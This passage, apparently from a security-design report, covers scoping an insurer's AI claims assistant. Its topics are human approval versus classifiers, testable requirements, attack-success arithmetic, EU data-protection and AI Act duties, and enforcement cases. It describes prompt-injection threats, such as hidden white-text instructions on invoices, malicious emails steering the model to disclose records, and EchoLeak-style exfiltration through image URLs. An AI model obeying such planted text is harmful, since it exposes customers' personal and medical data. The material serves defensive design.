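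Human approval did worst in that test. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The classifier blocked 89% of these commands, while 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused them. Testers became less careful as the session went on, with the refusal rate falling from about 17% early on to about 5% after fifty or more requests. In everyday use, the agent's users approve 97% of permission requests.

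The company had an interest in this outcome, since it was about to make the classifier the default. The testers also had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than someone protecting real data. But the finding is consistent with Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' warning that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions. Willison, who worries more than Anthropic about hidden instructions, accepts that the classifier is better than constantly asking people for approval.

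In Anthropic's figures, users rejected 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its requests for single permissions. They may have rejected plans because they disliked them, not because they saw a danger, but they seem at least to have read them. The insurer should therefore ask for approval rarely, and only when the reviewer has something to judge, such as a plan.

To oversee a system effectively, reviewers also need the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act, and procedures for what happens next, according to *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with thirty experts. A supervisor who sees only the final output may lack the information, because the harmful step could have happened earlier, in a search or a tool call. The list is based on expert judgement, not measurements,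 but it is easy to apply to a claims handler who checks drafts. She has the power to intervene because she can press "reject". To have enough information, she needs to see the draft beside the record it came from, after software has removed links, images and invisible characters. She also needs to know whom to tell when a draft looks wrong, and her manager must not judge her by the five-minute target.

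For a general-purpose coding agent, models and filters may be the best protection available, because nobody can list in advance what a programmer will ask for. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues concede that their designs do not secure such agents. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, because its classifier reduces the risk without eliminating it. The insurer can list its system's tasks in advance, and a single malicious email could make the system send a medical report to a stranger. The insurer should also use a resistant model and a filter, but its limits on records and actions should hold even when both fail.

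## How do threats become requirements that can be tested?

The insurer's redesigned assistant protects customers only while its limits stay in place. A developer fixing a bug may later expand the database login's permissions without knowing why a colleague restricted them. To prevent this, the team has to turn each limit into a requirement that testers can check and that someone is responsible for.

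### From a threat to a requirement

The top threat on the insurer's list is that hidden instructions make the assistant send a customer's records to a stranger. The requirement "the assistant shall be secure" is too vague to test, because two testers could examine the same system, disagree about whether it complies, and have no way to settle the matter. "The assistant shall resist prompt injection" is more specific, but it covers one method of attack instead of the harm. The assistant could meet it and still give a customer's payment date to an impostor who simply asks, since that involves no injection.

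A checkable requirement settles five things.

1. The condition describes when the rule has to hold. Here it holds whatever a message contains and whatever the model returns.
2. The measure is what testers count, in this case automatic replies that contain claim details of anyone except the logged-in customer.
3. The threshold is the highest acceptable count. The insurer chooses zero, because it cannot take back a disclosure.
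4. The owner is a named person with the power to stop a release, such as the manager of claims software.
5. The consequence is what happens after a failed test or a breach in service. The release waits, or automatic replies stop and claims handlers answer everything until developers have repaired the fault.

A team in a hurry will probably not specify what happens if a test fails. If one then fails three days before launch, the team will have to negotiate whether to delay, and the tester may be the only person who wants to wait.

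Weak requirements are an old problem in ordinary software. Appel (2025), in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, cites a 2021 literature review that lists common failings in how teams handle security requirements, including failure to negotiate them properly (a frequency of 46%) and failure to validate them (40%).

The insurer can write four more requirements in the same form, two of them about privacy.

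| Condition | Measure | Threshold | Owner | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant uses its database login. | Fields the login can read, and records it can change | Three readable fields and no changeable records | Database administrator | The administrator disables the login. |
| The assistant sends a message to the model provider (privacy). | Customer data in the request that the customer did not type into the message | None | Head of claims | Messages go straight to claims handlers. |
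| Ninety days have passed since a message arrived (privacy). | Copies of the message in the insurer's logs and the provider's storage | None | Operations manager | Developers stop logging the text of messages. |
| A customer sends a complaint. | Complaints that receive an automatic reply | At most 2% | Head of customer service | Claims handlers read every message before a reply goes out. |

A privacy violation often produces no error message, so testers have to create a case that would reveal it. For the ninety-day rule, they can send a message from an invented customer and search the logs for her name three months later. They cannot search the provider's storage, so the insurer has to rely on a written confirmation, which is weaker evidence. Testers can check purpose limitation by logging in as a member of the pricing department and trying to search customers' messages, and any message the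 search returns counts as a breach.

### Why stopping 99% of attacks is not enough

The insurer can tolerate a few automatic replies to complaints, because they annoy customers without exposing anyone's data. An acceptable rate for disclosures is much harder to set. If the insurer had kept its original design and relied on a filter that stops 99% of malicious messages, the other 1% would still reach a model that can open any record.

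The formula for the chance of extracting memorised text from a model also applies to attacks. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.01, an attacker has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and a chance of over 99% in 500.

The team can also work backwards from the risk it will accept. If it wants at most a 1% chance of any disclosure in 500 attempts, it can solve 1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰ = 0.01 for p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Here p is about 0.00002, or one success in 50,000 attempts, so the filter would have to stop 99.998% of attacks.

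Testers then have to show that the filter is that good. A filter that lets through one attack in 50,000 could pass a short test by luck. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is lower, testers need enough trials that such a filter would have at most a 5% chance of stopping every attack. If p is the one-in-50,000 rate and N is the number of trials, then (1 − p)ᴺ ≤ 0.05, so N is about 3/p, or 150,000 trials without a failure. If one attack gets through, they need about 237,000 trials in total to make the same claim.

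| Chance that one attempt succeeds | At least one success in 100 attempts | At least one success in 500 attempts | Failure-free trials needed to show a lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 50,000 | 0.2% | 1% | 150,000 |

A computer that needs ten seconds per trial could run 150,000 trials in about 17 days, but finding 150,000 attacks that really differ is much harder. Testers usually vary a limited number of ideas, as in the test of Anthropic's classifier that repeated 72 scenarios ten times. If the insurer's testers tried 300 distinct attacks and the filter stopped them all, they could claim that fewer than 1 in 100 attacks succeed, which is far from the target.

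### Attackers who learn

The formula treats attempts as independent, like throws of a die. An attacker who reads the replies can change his wording after every failure, so his chances improve as he goes. Once he finds a message that works, he can send it again with another customer's name.

Reusing a successful message greatly increases the damage. With p = 0.01, the insurer should expect about 5 disclosures from 500 independent attempts. If the attacker instead keeps trying until one message works and then reuses it successfully every time, his first success takes 100 attempts on average, and the insurer should expect about 400 disclosures from the same 500 attempts.

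A measured success rate therefore describes the attacks in the test and may be a poor guide to what the next attacker can do. The insurer can add a requirement based on effort. For example, two testers who know the design and may revise their messages after every reply must fail to obtain anyone else's details within five working days. A pass shows how much skilled effort the system has withstood, though not the probability that an attack will succeed.

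### Rules that do not depend on wording

A requirement is easier to test when it concerns what the system can do. If the assistant has no tool that can send data out, a manipulated model can't send data out, however clever the message was. A tester can check this by reading the list of tools and trying each one, since there are perhaps five tools and far too many possible messages to list.

The insurer can check its rule about other customers' claim details in a similar way. The testers replace the language model with a small program that returns whatever they choose, such as another customer's name, a database command or an item that isn't on the list. They then check that the reply still contains only the logged-in customer's details. The testers assume an attacker fully controls the model, so they don't have to estimate how often attacks succeed. Only four items are valid, so the testers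 can try all of them, along with a wide range of invalid ones.

Rules of this kind fail if the list of tools is incomplete. EchoLeak sent data out through an image URL, which few people would think of as a tool. A developer can also add a new route for data to leave by accident, so the insurer should run these tests automatically before every release.

Rates are still the right measure for mistakes that no structural rule can prevent, such as an automatic reply to a complaint. A sample of 400 past complaints is enough to test the 2% threshold. If the model sorts at most 3 of them wrongly, the insurer can claim with 95% confidence that the true error rate is below 2% for similar complaints.

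### What published methods add

In *SecMLOps*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) have machine-learning teams complete six steps in order before designing the system: identify assets, analyse threats with STRIDE, set security goals, derive requirements, choose controls and write policies. They divide the work among eight roles, from a business stakeholder to a dedicated security engineer. Small teams may have to merge some roles, which Zhang and colleagues say can weaken the separation of duties.

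The worked example, a system that detects pedestrians for self-driving cars, shows how easily a measure can be left out. One requirement asks only for a model that is less susceptible to manipulation. The security policy later requires a model to keep at least 80% of its baseline performance against two standard attacks of limited strength, but it does not define performance.

Zhang and colleagues report the miss rate, which is roughly the share of pedestrians that the detector overlooks. It was 9.9% for the undefended model without an attack and 14.9% for the defended model under one of the two attacks. The defended model passes if performance means the share of pedestrians found, because it kept about 94% of the baseline, but it fails if performance means the miss rate, which was about 50% higher than the baseline. Zhang and colleagues also matched the thresholds to their experimental results.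 The policy therefore reflects what their model could achieve, but it should start from how many overlooked pedestrians a carmaker can accept.

The experiments tested a combination of defences on this one detector. Under the same attack, the undefended model had a miss rate of 35.6%, so the defences helped. But they also raised the miss rate when there was no attack from 9.9% to 11.4%, and increased the time per image from 39 to 47 milliseconds. A team that sets a threshold for resistance should therefore also set limits on lost accuracy and speed. Zhang and colleagues did not compare a team that followed their process with one that didn't, so the benefit of the process itself is untested.

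Many requirements for agents have to hold in several places in the code. In *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026), the analyst identifies which other qualities each of the agent's tasks affects. A call to the language model, for instance, affects security, cost, reliability and the record of what happened. Yu derives 12 reusable patterns from this analysis, each linking a goal to a piece of code. One of them, the Tool Scope Sandbox, checks every tool call against lists of permitted folders, commands and internet domains. Another, the Prompt Guard, scans input for known signs of an attack, which is the kind of filter that David C distrusts.

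Yu applied the method to ZeroClaw, an open-source agent framework, and found three pieces of code that limit the rate of requests. The framework also had three ways of checking which files the agent may open, so a developer who repaired one could leave the others vulnerable. It had no structured record of the agent's actions. In a reconstruction of part of the code, Yu replaced about 195 lines for rate limits with eight one-line annotations that refer to the same rule. Yu did not attack the framework, so the study supports using the method to find gaps but does not show that the patterns stop attackers. The insurer can still apply the main idea by enforcing each requirement at a single point, where one set of tests covers every route.

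Language models can draft the requirements. Takaronis, Kollarou and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLMs to Elicit Security Requirements for Service-Oriented Cyber Ranges*, gave five models the same description of a platform for practising cyberattacks and defence. The models produced 84 requirements, which the researchers merged by hand into 27. Five security experts then rated each one, judging it necessary in 98.5% of ratings and clear in 87.4%, but testable in only 44.4%.

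For example, one of the drafts requires least privilege for every user and service, to be checked by an "access review". Nobody has stated which permissions that allows, so the reviewer has nothing to compare the actual permissions with. For the insurer's database login, least privilege means read access to three fields.

A model's draft can't make up for a gap in the project's objectives. One of the five models proposed a requirement on availability, and Takaronis and colleagues dropped it because none of their security objectives covered availability. The experts rated only the requirements on the final list, so their scores don't measure whether the list was complete. Nine of the 27 requirements came from a single model, which is a reason to use several models. The insurer's team could use such drafts to find conditions it has overlooked, and set the measures and thresholds itself.

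### When nobody knows the requirements yet

Researchers exploring a new dataset often don't know what they will build from it, and the makers of a general-purpose assistant can't list everything people will ask it to do. Both groups might object that requirements written at the start would be guesses that constrain the project needlessly.

Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) accept much of this in *From Failure to Alignment*. They consider a complete specification in advance unrealistic for systems that learn from data, and their framework, REAL, uses failures to improve the requirements. It starts from an established formula in requirements engineering, D, S ⊨ R, which means that a system built to the specification S meets the requirements R if the assumptions D about the world are true. When the system fails, the formula doesn't hold, and any of D, S or R may be wrong.

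Suppose the insurer's assistant shows a payment date to the claimant's former husband, who still knows her password. The software has worked as specified, but the team wrongly assumed that only the claimant uses her login. The team can change the specification by adding a code sent to her phone, restate the assumption to allow for shared passwords, or revise the requirement so that replies omit payment dates.

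Bennaceur and colleagues tried REAL on a simulated car that brakes for pedestrians. The first version's detector was not confident enough about small figures to trigger the brakes, and the car hit children in every run of the scenarios that isolated this problem. A larger detector was more accurate but slower, so the car still braked too late at short distances. Further training on 1,000 labelled examples of children eliminated the collisions in normal weather. In another version, the car began to brake at 30% confidence, which reduced collisions with children to 2 in 25 runs. The researchers also rewrote the requirements to state limits on visibility and thresholds for confidence and reaction time.

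Two collisions in 25 runs are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 23%. The study included no attackers, no real stakeholders and no comparison with another method. It demonstrates how the framework works, and Bennaceur and colleagues do not claim that the framework outperforms existing practice.

The best answer to the objection is that all the collisions took place in a simulator. A team can learn its requirements from failures that harm nobody, and it can set limits on an experiment without knowing the result. For example, the insurer can restrict the first trial to invented messages, with no claims data, without knowing how well a model sorts messages.

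The insurer can therefore scope the project in stages, each with its own limits and a stated condition the team must meet before starting the next.

| Stage | What the team may do | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment | Test models for six weeks on invented messages, without any connection to the claims database | The model sorts messages well enough to justify a trial. |
| Silent trial | Let the model sort real messages while claims handlers answer all of them | The model sorts no more than 3 of 400 complaints wrongly. |
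| Small release | Send prepared replies to 500 customers who have agreed to take part | All five requirements hold for three months. |
| Full service | Offer prepared replies to all customers who log in | The scope stays closed until a named event reopens it. |

The limits matter most at the end of the experiment. In the earlier example, a prototype went live with a developer's login, and its risky settings became permanent without anyone having to decide that they should. If the experiment's logins expire after six weeks, the team has to ask for new ones, and someone has to approve them. The two privacy requirements already apply in the silent trial, because the provider receives real messages even though the assistant sends no replies. The absence of leaks during the small release is weak evidence about attackers, who may not have noticed the assistant yet, so testers still have to attack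 it themselves.

Staging is less helpful for a general-purpose agent, whose tasks remain open-ended even in full service. Its makers can instead set limits that apply to every task, such as which folders it may read, which internet domains it may contact and how much it may spend. Yu's Tool Scope Sandbox and Token Budget patterns are limits of this kind. Yu acknowledges that both make the agent less capable. A programmer, for example, will sometimes need a file outside the permitted folders. The makers can have the agent ask the programmer to approve the exception, provided such requests are rare enough that people still read them.

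### What reopens the scope

Each requirement depends on assumptions that change after launch, so the team should list in advance the events that will prompt a review of the threat model.

| Event | Example at the insurer | What the team has to check again |
|---|---|---|
| New data source | The assistant starts to read repair invoices. | Whether outsiders' text can influence replies, and whose personal data the invoices contain |
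| New tool | Customers can ask the assistant to send them their policy documents. | Whether a manipulated model could choose the recipient or the document |
| New user group | Garages receive logins. | Which fields a garage may see |
| New model | The supplier withdraws the current version. | The rate of automatic replies to complaints |
| Broken assumption | The provider extends its storage from 30 days to a year. | The ninety-day rule and the contract |

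Changing the model has little effect on the rule about other customers' claim details, because testers checked that rule with the model removed. The insurer can't always choose when the model changes, so its contract should require the supplier to announce new versions in advance.

Reviews at fixed dates may come too late. Yu compared four snapshots of ZeroClaw and found that its code had grown 3.4-fold in seven days. The new code had the same scattered checks as the old code, so the share of files with rate limits stayed at about 15%.

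Written records can also become outdated. Appel cites a 2022 study in which fewer than half of the published models examined had a model card, a standard description of a model's purpose and limits. Fewer than a fifth of the cards had anything in the section on risks and limitations. Appel proposes adding a security section to such documents, but that section may also be left blank.

The insurer can store part of the scope in a form that its release software can read, so that it doesn't have to rely on people's memory. This part would list the permitted data sources, tools, user groups, login permissions and model version. Before every release, the software compares the list with the system and stops the release if they differ. A developer who adds a tool then has to ask the scope's owner to change the list, and the owner reviews only the requirements that the tool affects.

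## What do laws, standards and official guidance ask for before development?

EU law requires an insurer with customers in the EU to decide how to protect their data while it is still planning the assistant, and to assess the risks to those customers before it uses the assistant to handle their emails. Most documents written specifically about AI security are only advice. No authority can fine the insurer for ignoring them, although a business partner can make them binding by contract.

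### Data protection by design

The GDPR places its duties mainly on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. Here the controller is the insurer, and a company that runs the rented model on its behalf is usually a processor. Under *Article 25 Data protection by design and by default*, the controller must take suitable technical and organisational measures both when it determines "the means for processing" and during the processing.

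Under the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2020), the means of processing include everything from the system's architecture to its appearance on the screen. The duty to build in data protection begins while the controller is still deciding how the processing will work, which in a software project is during scoping. For example, an insurer is determining the means when it decides whether a login will give access to every policy record or to only three fields.

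Article 25 requires no particular measure. Every controller, large or small, has to choose measures that work for its own case and be able to demonstrate that they do, for example with error rates, a fall in complaints or a written explanation of its reasoning. The insurer's requirements, with their measures and thresholds, would be good evidence. The insurer may consider cost when it chooses between effective measures, but cost does not excuse processing that breaks the data protection principles.

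Article 25 also requires that, by default, a system process only the data each purpose needs. If the assistant only needs to look up a payment date, giving it a login that also opens medical reports would be hard to defend.

Article 25 does not directly bind companies that make software for others, and the EDPB only encourages them to help their customers comply. The insurer is therefore responsible for what its model provider does with the emails, and it has the most influence over the provider before signing the contract.

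### The impact assessment

The GDPR requires a controller to carry out an impact assessment when processing is likely to create a high risk for people, particularly if it uses new technology (GDPR.eu, *Art. 35 GDPR Data protection impact assessment*). Large-scale processing of health data always requires one. The law sets no number for "large scale", but an insurer whose assistant reads thousands of emails about injuries should expect to need an assessment.

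The GDPR sets the deadline for a data protection impact assessment as "prior to the processing", which can fall after development starts. The insurer could build a prototype on invented emails and assess the risks before using real ones. But the developer who tried the assistant on 200 old emails was already processing personal data. *Data Protection Impact Assessment (Article 35 GDPR)*, a lawyer's commentary, places the assessment in the planning stage. Assessing the risks then also costs less, because the team can still change the design.

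Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment to include at least a description of the processing, an assessment of whether it is necessary and proportionate, an assessment of the risks, and the measures against them. The EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026) arranges this content in a fixed order, and the EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’) Explainer* (2026) explains each entry. The insurer would take the following steps.

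1. The team names the insurer, its suppliers and the people doing the assessment. It also records what the assessment leaves out, and why.
2. It lists the personal data, every purpose and any later use, then follows the data from collection to deletion. The drawing from the threat model covers much of this.
3. It gives a legal basis for each purpose and a further justification for using health data. For each kind of data, it explains why the assistant needs it, who receives it and how long the insurer keeps it.
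4. It lists its protections and marks each as planned, partially implemented or implemented. A protection counts as implemented only if there is evidence that it works in the live system.
5. It describes the harm the assistant could do even if everything works as designed. It then considers whether something less intrusive would serve the purpose, such as a web page behind a login, and whether the benefits justify the harm.
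6. It describes what could go wrong through faults, mistakes, dishonest staff or attackers, including at least unauthorised access, unwanted changes and loss of data. It rates each risk for likelihood and severity and decides which risks are acceptable.
7. It adds measures against the unacceptable risks, rates what remains, and assigns people and dates.
8. It records the advice of the data protection officer, the organisation's adviser on this law, if it has one. It also consults customers or their representatives where appropriate, or explains why it did not.
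9. It abandons the processing, consults the data protection authority, approves the processing, or approves it on stated conditions. A responsible official, such as the managing director, approves the finished assessment.

The pricing department's searches belong in step 5 if managers plan to use claims emails for pricing, because the harm then follows from the design. They belong in step 6 if an employee runs them without permission, which is insider abuse. A team that thinks only about attackers would overlook the planned use.

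The EDPB includes planned measures in the first rating in step 6, so a team can get a reassuring score from protections that nobody has built yet. It also warns that a very severe risk may be unacceptable however unlikely the event is. The insurer's team multiplied likelihood by harm, which gave a backdoored model a score of 3 and misuse of the log a score of 4. Those scores are a sensible guide to what to work on first, but not to which risks the insurer can accept.

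The law firm Matheson's *EDPB adopts common DPIA template* explains that if a high risk remains, the insurer must consult the data protection authority before proceeding. The authority has eight weeks to give written advice and can take six more in complex cases, so the project may wait more than three months. The insurer must also review the assessment when the risk changes, which fits its list of events that reopen the scope.

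An organisation that skips the assessment or does it badly risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The same ceiling applies to breaches of Article 25.

Controllers may use methods other than the template, which the board adopted for consultation in March 2026. After the consultation, national authorities will either adopt it as their only standard or align their own templates with it, according to the EDPB's *Enhancing compliance and consistency*. The rules on when to assess may change too. In October 2026 the Council, which represents the member states, backed a single EU list of high-risk processing and common templates (law firm Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026)). This is only a negotiating position, and talks cannot begin until the European Parliament has agreed its own, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise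 simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. For now, the insurer has to consult its national authority's list.

### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes further for systems it classes as high-risk. Most of its requirements apply to the provider, the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it into use under its own name.

Article 9 requires a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider must identify known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from predictable misuse. It must then remove or reduce them through design as far as technically feasible and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also test the system against metrics and thresholds it defined in advance, so a scope without measurable requirements makes compliance difficult.

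Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It covers poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause errors, and attacks on confidentiality. It doesn't name prompt injection, but it does cover attempts by outsiders, such as the fraudster with the doctored invoice, to exploit a system's weaknesses to change its use or output. Providers who breach the high-risk rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

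The insurer's claims assistant is probably not high-risk. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists the Act's high-risk areas, which include risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance but not routine letters about claims. If the pricing department used a model to estimate customers' health from their emails and set health insurance premiums accordingly, the insurer would have to meet both articles. A small change of purpose can move a project into a much stricter category, which is another reason to write the purpose down.

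The high-risk rules do not apply yet. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as recruitment, credit and insurance pricing. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and lifts, they will apply from 2 August 2028. Legal 500 still gave these dates on 20 November 2026 and notes that they are fixed. The legislators blamed the delay on late technical standards and slow national authorities, but the new dates do not depend on either.

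A system already in use before the relevant date falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) reported criticism of this rule while the amendment was still being negotiated. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, said that a hiring system marketed before December 2027 might stay outside the Act indefinitely. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, saw an incentive to release the riskiest systems early.

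An insurer that rushed out a health-pricing model in November 2027 could avoid these duties for a while, but data protection law would still apply, and the first major redesign would bring the model under the Act. The team would then have to meet requirements it had not planned for, when customers already depended on the system.

Other parts of the Act already affect the claims assistant. Since 2 August 2026, people must be told when they are dealing with an AI system, so the insurer should include that notice in the scope, along with the wording of the prepared replies. The EU's AI Office can also now inspect certain systems built on general-purpose models and impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

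### Products that contain AI

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software sold in the EU, whether or not they contain AI. Manufacturers must assess a product's cybersecurity risks and take the results into account from the planning stage onwards. Most of the Act's duties apply from 11 December 2027, and breaches of the central ones can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover.

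The insurer does not sell its assistant, so these duties do not bind it, but they would if it sold the software to other insurers. They also affect it as a buyer, because the company that sells it a program for reading attachments will have to carry out such an assessment. A high-risk AI product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements can generally count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15.

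### Voluntary guidance

Most of the detailed advice on attackers is not legally binding. In November 2023 the UK's NCSC, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and partner agencies from 16 other countries published *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*. Its chapter on secure design advises organisations to teach staff about threats, model the threats to the system, plan for security as well as performance, and consider security when choosing a model. It also advises them to be confident that AI suits the task before they consider how to build the system. An insurer whose customers mostly want a payment date could decide at that point that it doesn't need AI.

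The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published in January 2025, is more exact. It assigns duties to roles, such as developers and the operators who put a system into use, and distinguishes what they "shall" do from what they "should" do. The code is voluntary, even where it uses "shall". Under the code, an organisation documents the business need, the security risks and its plan for dealing with them before deciding to create a system. The insurer's one-sentence scope contains only the business need.

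ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification in April 2025 and later into a European Standard, EN 304 223. Being a European Standard does not make it compulsory, but the insurer can cite its precise requirements in a supplier contract.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, has four functions called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. In Map, the function closest to scoping, a team records a system's intended purpose, users, legal setting, requirements and likely effects. The team should then know enough to make an initial decision on whether to go ahead. Teams can choose their own method and format for the record.

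In August 2025, NIST proposed versions of its security control catalogue for several uses of AI, including assistants based on language models and agents that act through tools. In December 2025, it published a preliminary draft that relates its general cybersecurity framework to AI. An insurer could use such lists to choose controls, but would still need its own requirements to judge whether the controls were good enough.

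The international standards bodies ISO and IEC sell several relevant standards. ISO/IEC 5338 (2023) describes the processes in an AI system's life cycle, and ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) gives guidance on impact assessments. Two narrower documents, ISO/IEC 27090 on security threats to AI and ISO/IEC 27091 on privacy, were still drafts in 2025. If a supplier claims to follow either, the insurer should ask which version.

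Unlike these, ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is a standard that outside auditors can certify an organisation against. The certificate covers the organisation's AI management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities and procedures. It shows that a supplier has a process for assessing risks, but it doesn't show that the supplier's model will ignore instructions hidden in white text on an invoice.

### Threat models, refusals and checks

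| Document | Does it require a threat model? | Can the outcome be "do not build"? | Does anyone check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 25 | No, but the controller must analyse risks to people. | Not as a formal step, though unlawful processing may not go ahead. | The data protection authority, usually after a complaint, a breach or an inquiry |
| GDPR, Article 35 | Not by name, but the board's template covers threats and their sources, including attackers. | Yes. "Rejected" is one of the template's four decisions. | The organisation itself, and the authority if a high risk remains |
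| AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | It requires an analysis of foreseeable risks and protection against listed attacks, with no set method. | In effect, if the remaining risk is unacceptable. | Mostly the provider itself, then national authorities |
| Cyber Resilience Act | It requires a cybersecurity risk assessment. | In effect, since a product that fails the requirements may not go on sale. | The manufacturer for most products, then national authorities |
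| 2023 guidelines | Recommended | Yes, if AI does not suit the task. | Nobody |
| UK code and ETSI standard | Yes, for those who adopt them | Yes. The assessment is part of deciding whether to create the system. | Nobody, unless a contract provides for it |
| NIST framework, Map function | Not by name | Yes | Nobody |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | It requires risk and impact assessments. | Not as a formal step | A paid auditor, if the organisation wants a certificate |

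The voluntary documents describe attackers better than the laws do, but only the laws carry penalties. The insurer can combine the two by attaching its threat model to the impact assessment. The managing director then signs a document that covers hidden instructions, and an investigator can later see what the insurer knew.

"Do not build" also has to be a realistic outcome. A team that assesses the risks in the week before launch can still tick "rejected" on the board's template, but it would then have to discard everything it has built. If it rejects the project during scoping, it loses a few weeks of planning.

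### Enforcement

Authorities have punished failures at this early stage, even in small trials. In 2019 the Swedish data protection authority fined the municipality of Skellefteå 200,000 kronor, about €20,000, after a school used face recognition to record the attendance of 22 pupils for three weeks. The authority found that the school had used sensitive data unlawfully, had not adequately assessed the impact and had not consulted the authority. If the insurer's six-week experiment used real emails, it would not be exempt just because it was an experiment.

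The largest of these cases involved a feature that worked as intended. Facebook let people upload phone numbers to find their friends, and outsiders used this to match numbers with profiles on a huge scale, without breaking into a database. Details of about 533 million users later appeared online. In November 2022 the Irish Data Protection Commission fined Facebook's owner, Meta, €265 million for breaches of Article 25. Facebook had let the same people look up far too many numbers, and an insurer that sets no limit on questions per sender makes a similar mistake.

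A regulator can also get a better assessment without a fine. In October 2023 the UK Information Commissioner's Office issued a preliminary notice to Snap over My AI, a chatbot in its Snapchat app. The office provisionally found that Snap had not adequately assessed the privacy risks, particularly to children, before launch. Snap carried out a more thorough review, and the office closed the case in May 2024, but millions of people had been able to use the chatbot in the meantime.

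In all three cases, regulators acted after the system was in use, and they examined organisations that had already attracted attention. Organisations don't have to publish their impact assessments, so outsiders cannot count how many AI projects complete one on time. There is no record for the AI Act's high-risk duties, which no authority can enforce before December 2027.

### Does the paperwork help?

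Lee Bygrave, a law professor in Oslo, analysed Article 25 of the GDPR in *Data Protection by Design and by Default* before the article took effect. He predicted that its flaws would probably limit its influence on how information systems are developed. In the survey by Boenisch and colleagues, most respondents to the GDPR question reported no change, which fits his prediction, but a survey of 64 people is too small to confirm it.

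Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, makes the opposite complaint about the AI Act, arguing that it overregulates and places excessive demands on high-risk systems. She considers the Omnibus changes more cosmetic than real because they mainly gave providers more time. If she is right, providers will face the same long list of duties in December 2027 and may treat it as a form to fill in. The data protection template could also encourage this habit, since it has more than thirty parts and the EDPB acknowledges that they partly repeat one another. A team could paste the same sentence about encryption into several of them.

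The best reason to have these documents is that other people need them later. Ponce Del Castillo (2026), in *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe’s Digital Safeguards*, warns that when an organisation no longer has to document its processing, individuals may find it harder to prove a violation. Authorities and courts may then have to reconstruct facts that the organisation used to record. For example, a customer whose medical report went to a stranger cannot see the assistant's permissions, so she depends on the insurer having recorded who chose them.

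That argument does not justify a document that nobody compares with the system. The insurer can avoid this by testing every protection marked "implemented" in step 4. For example, if the assessment lists three fields that the database login can read, someone logs in and tries to open a fourth.

Written records may soon matter more, because regulators could hear about fewer leaks. Organisations must currently report a personal data breach to the authority unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. According to Lewis Silkin, the Council's position from October 2026 would limit reporting to breaches likely to pose a high risk and extend the deadline from 72 to 96 hours. An insurer whose assistant sent one customer's payment date to a stranger might then not have to report it.
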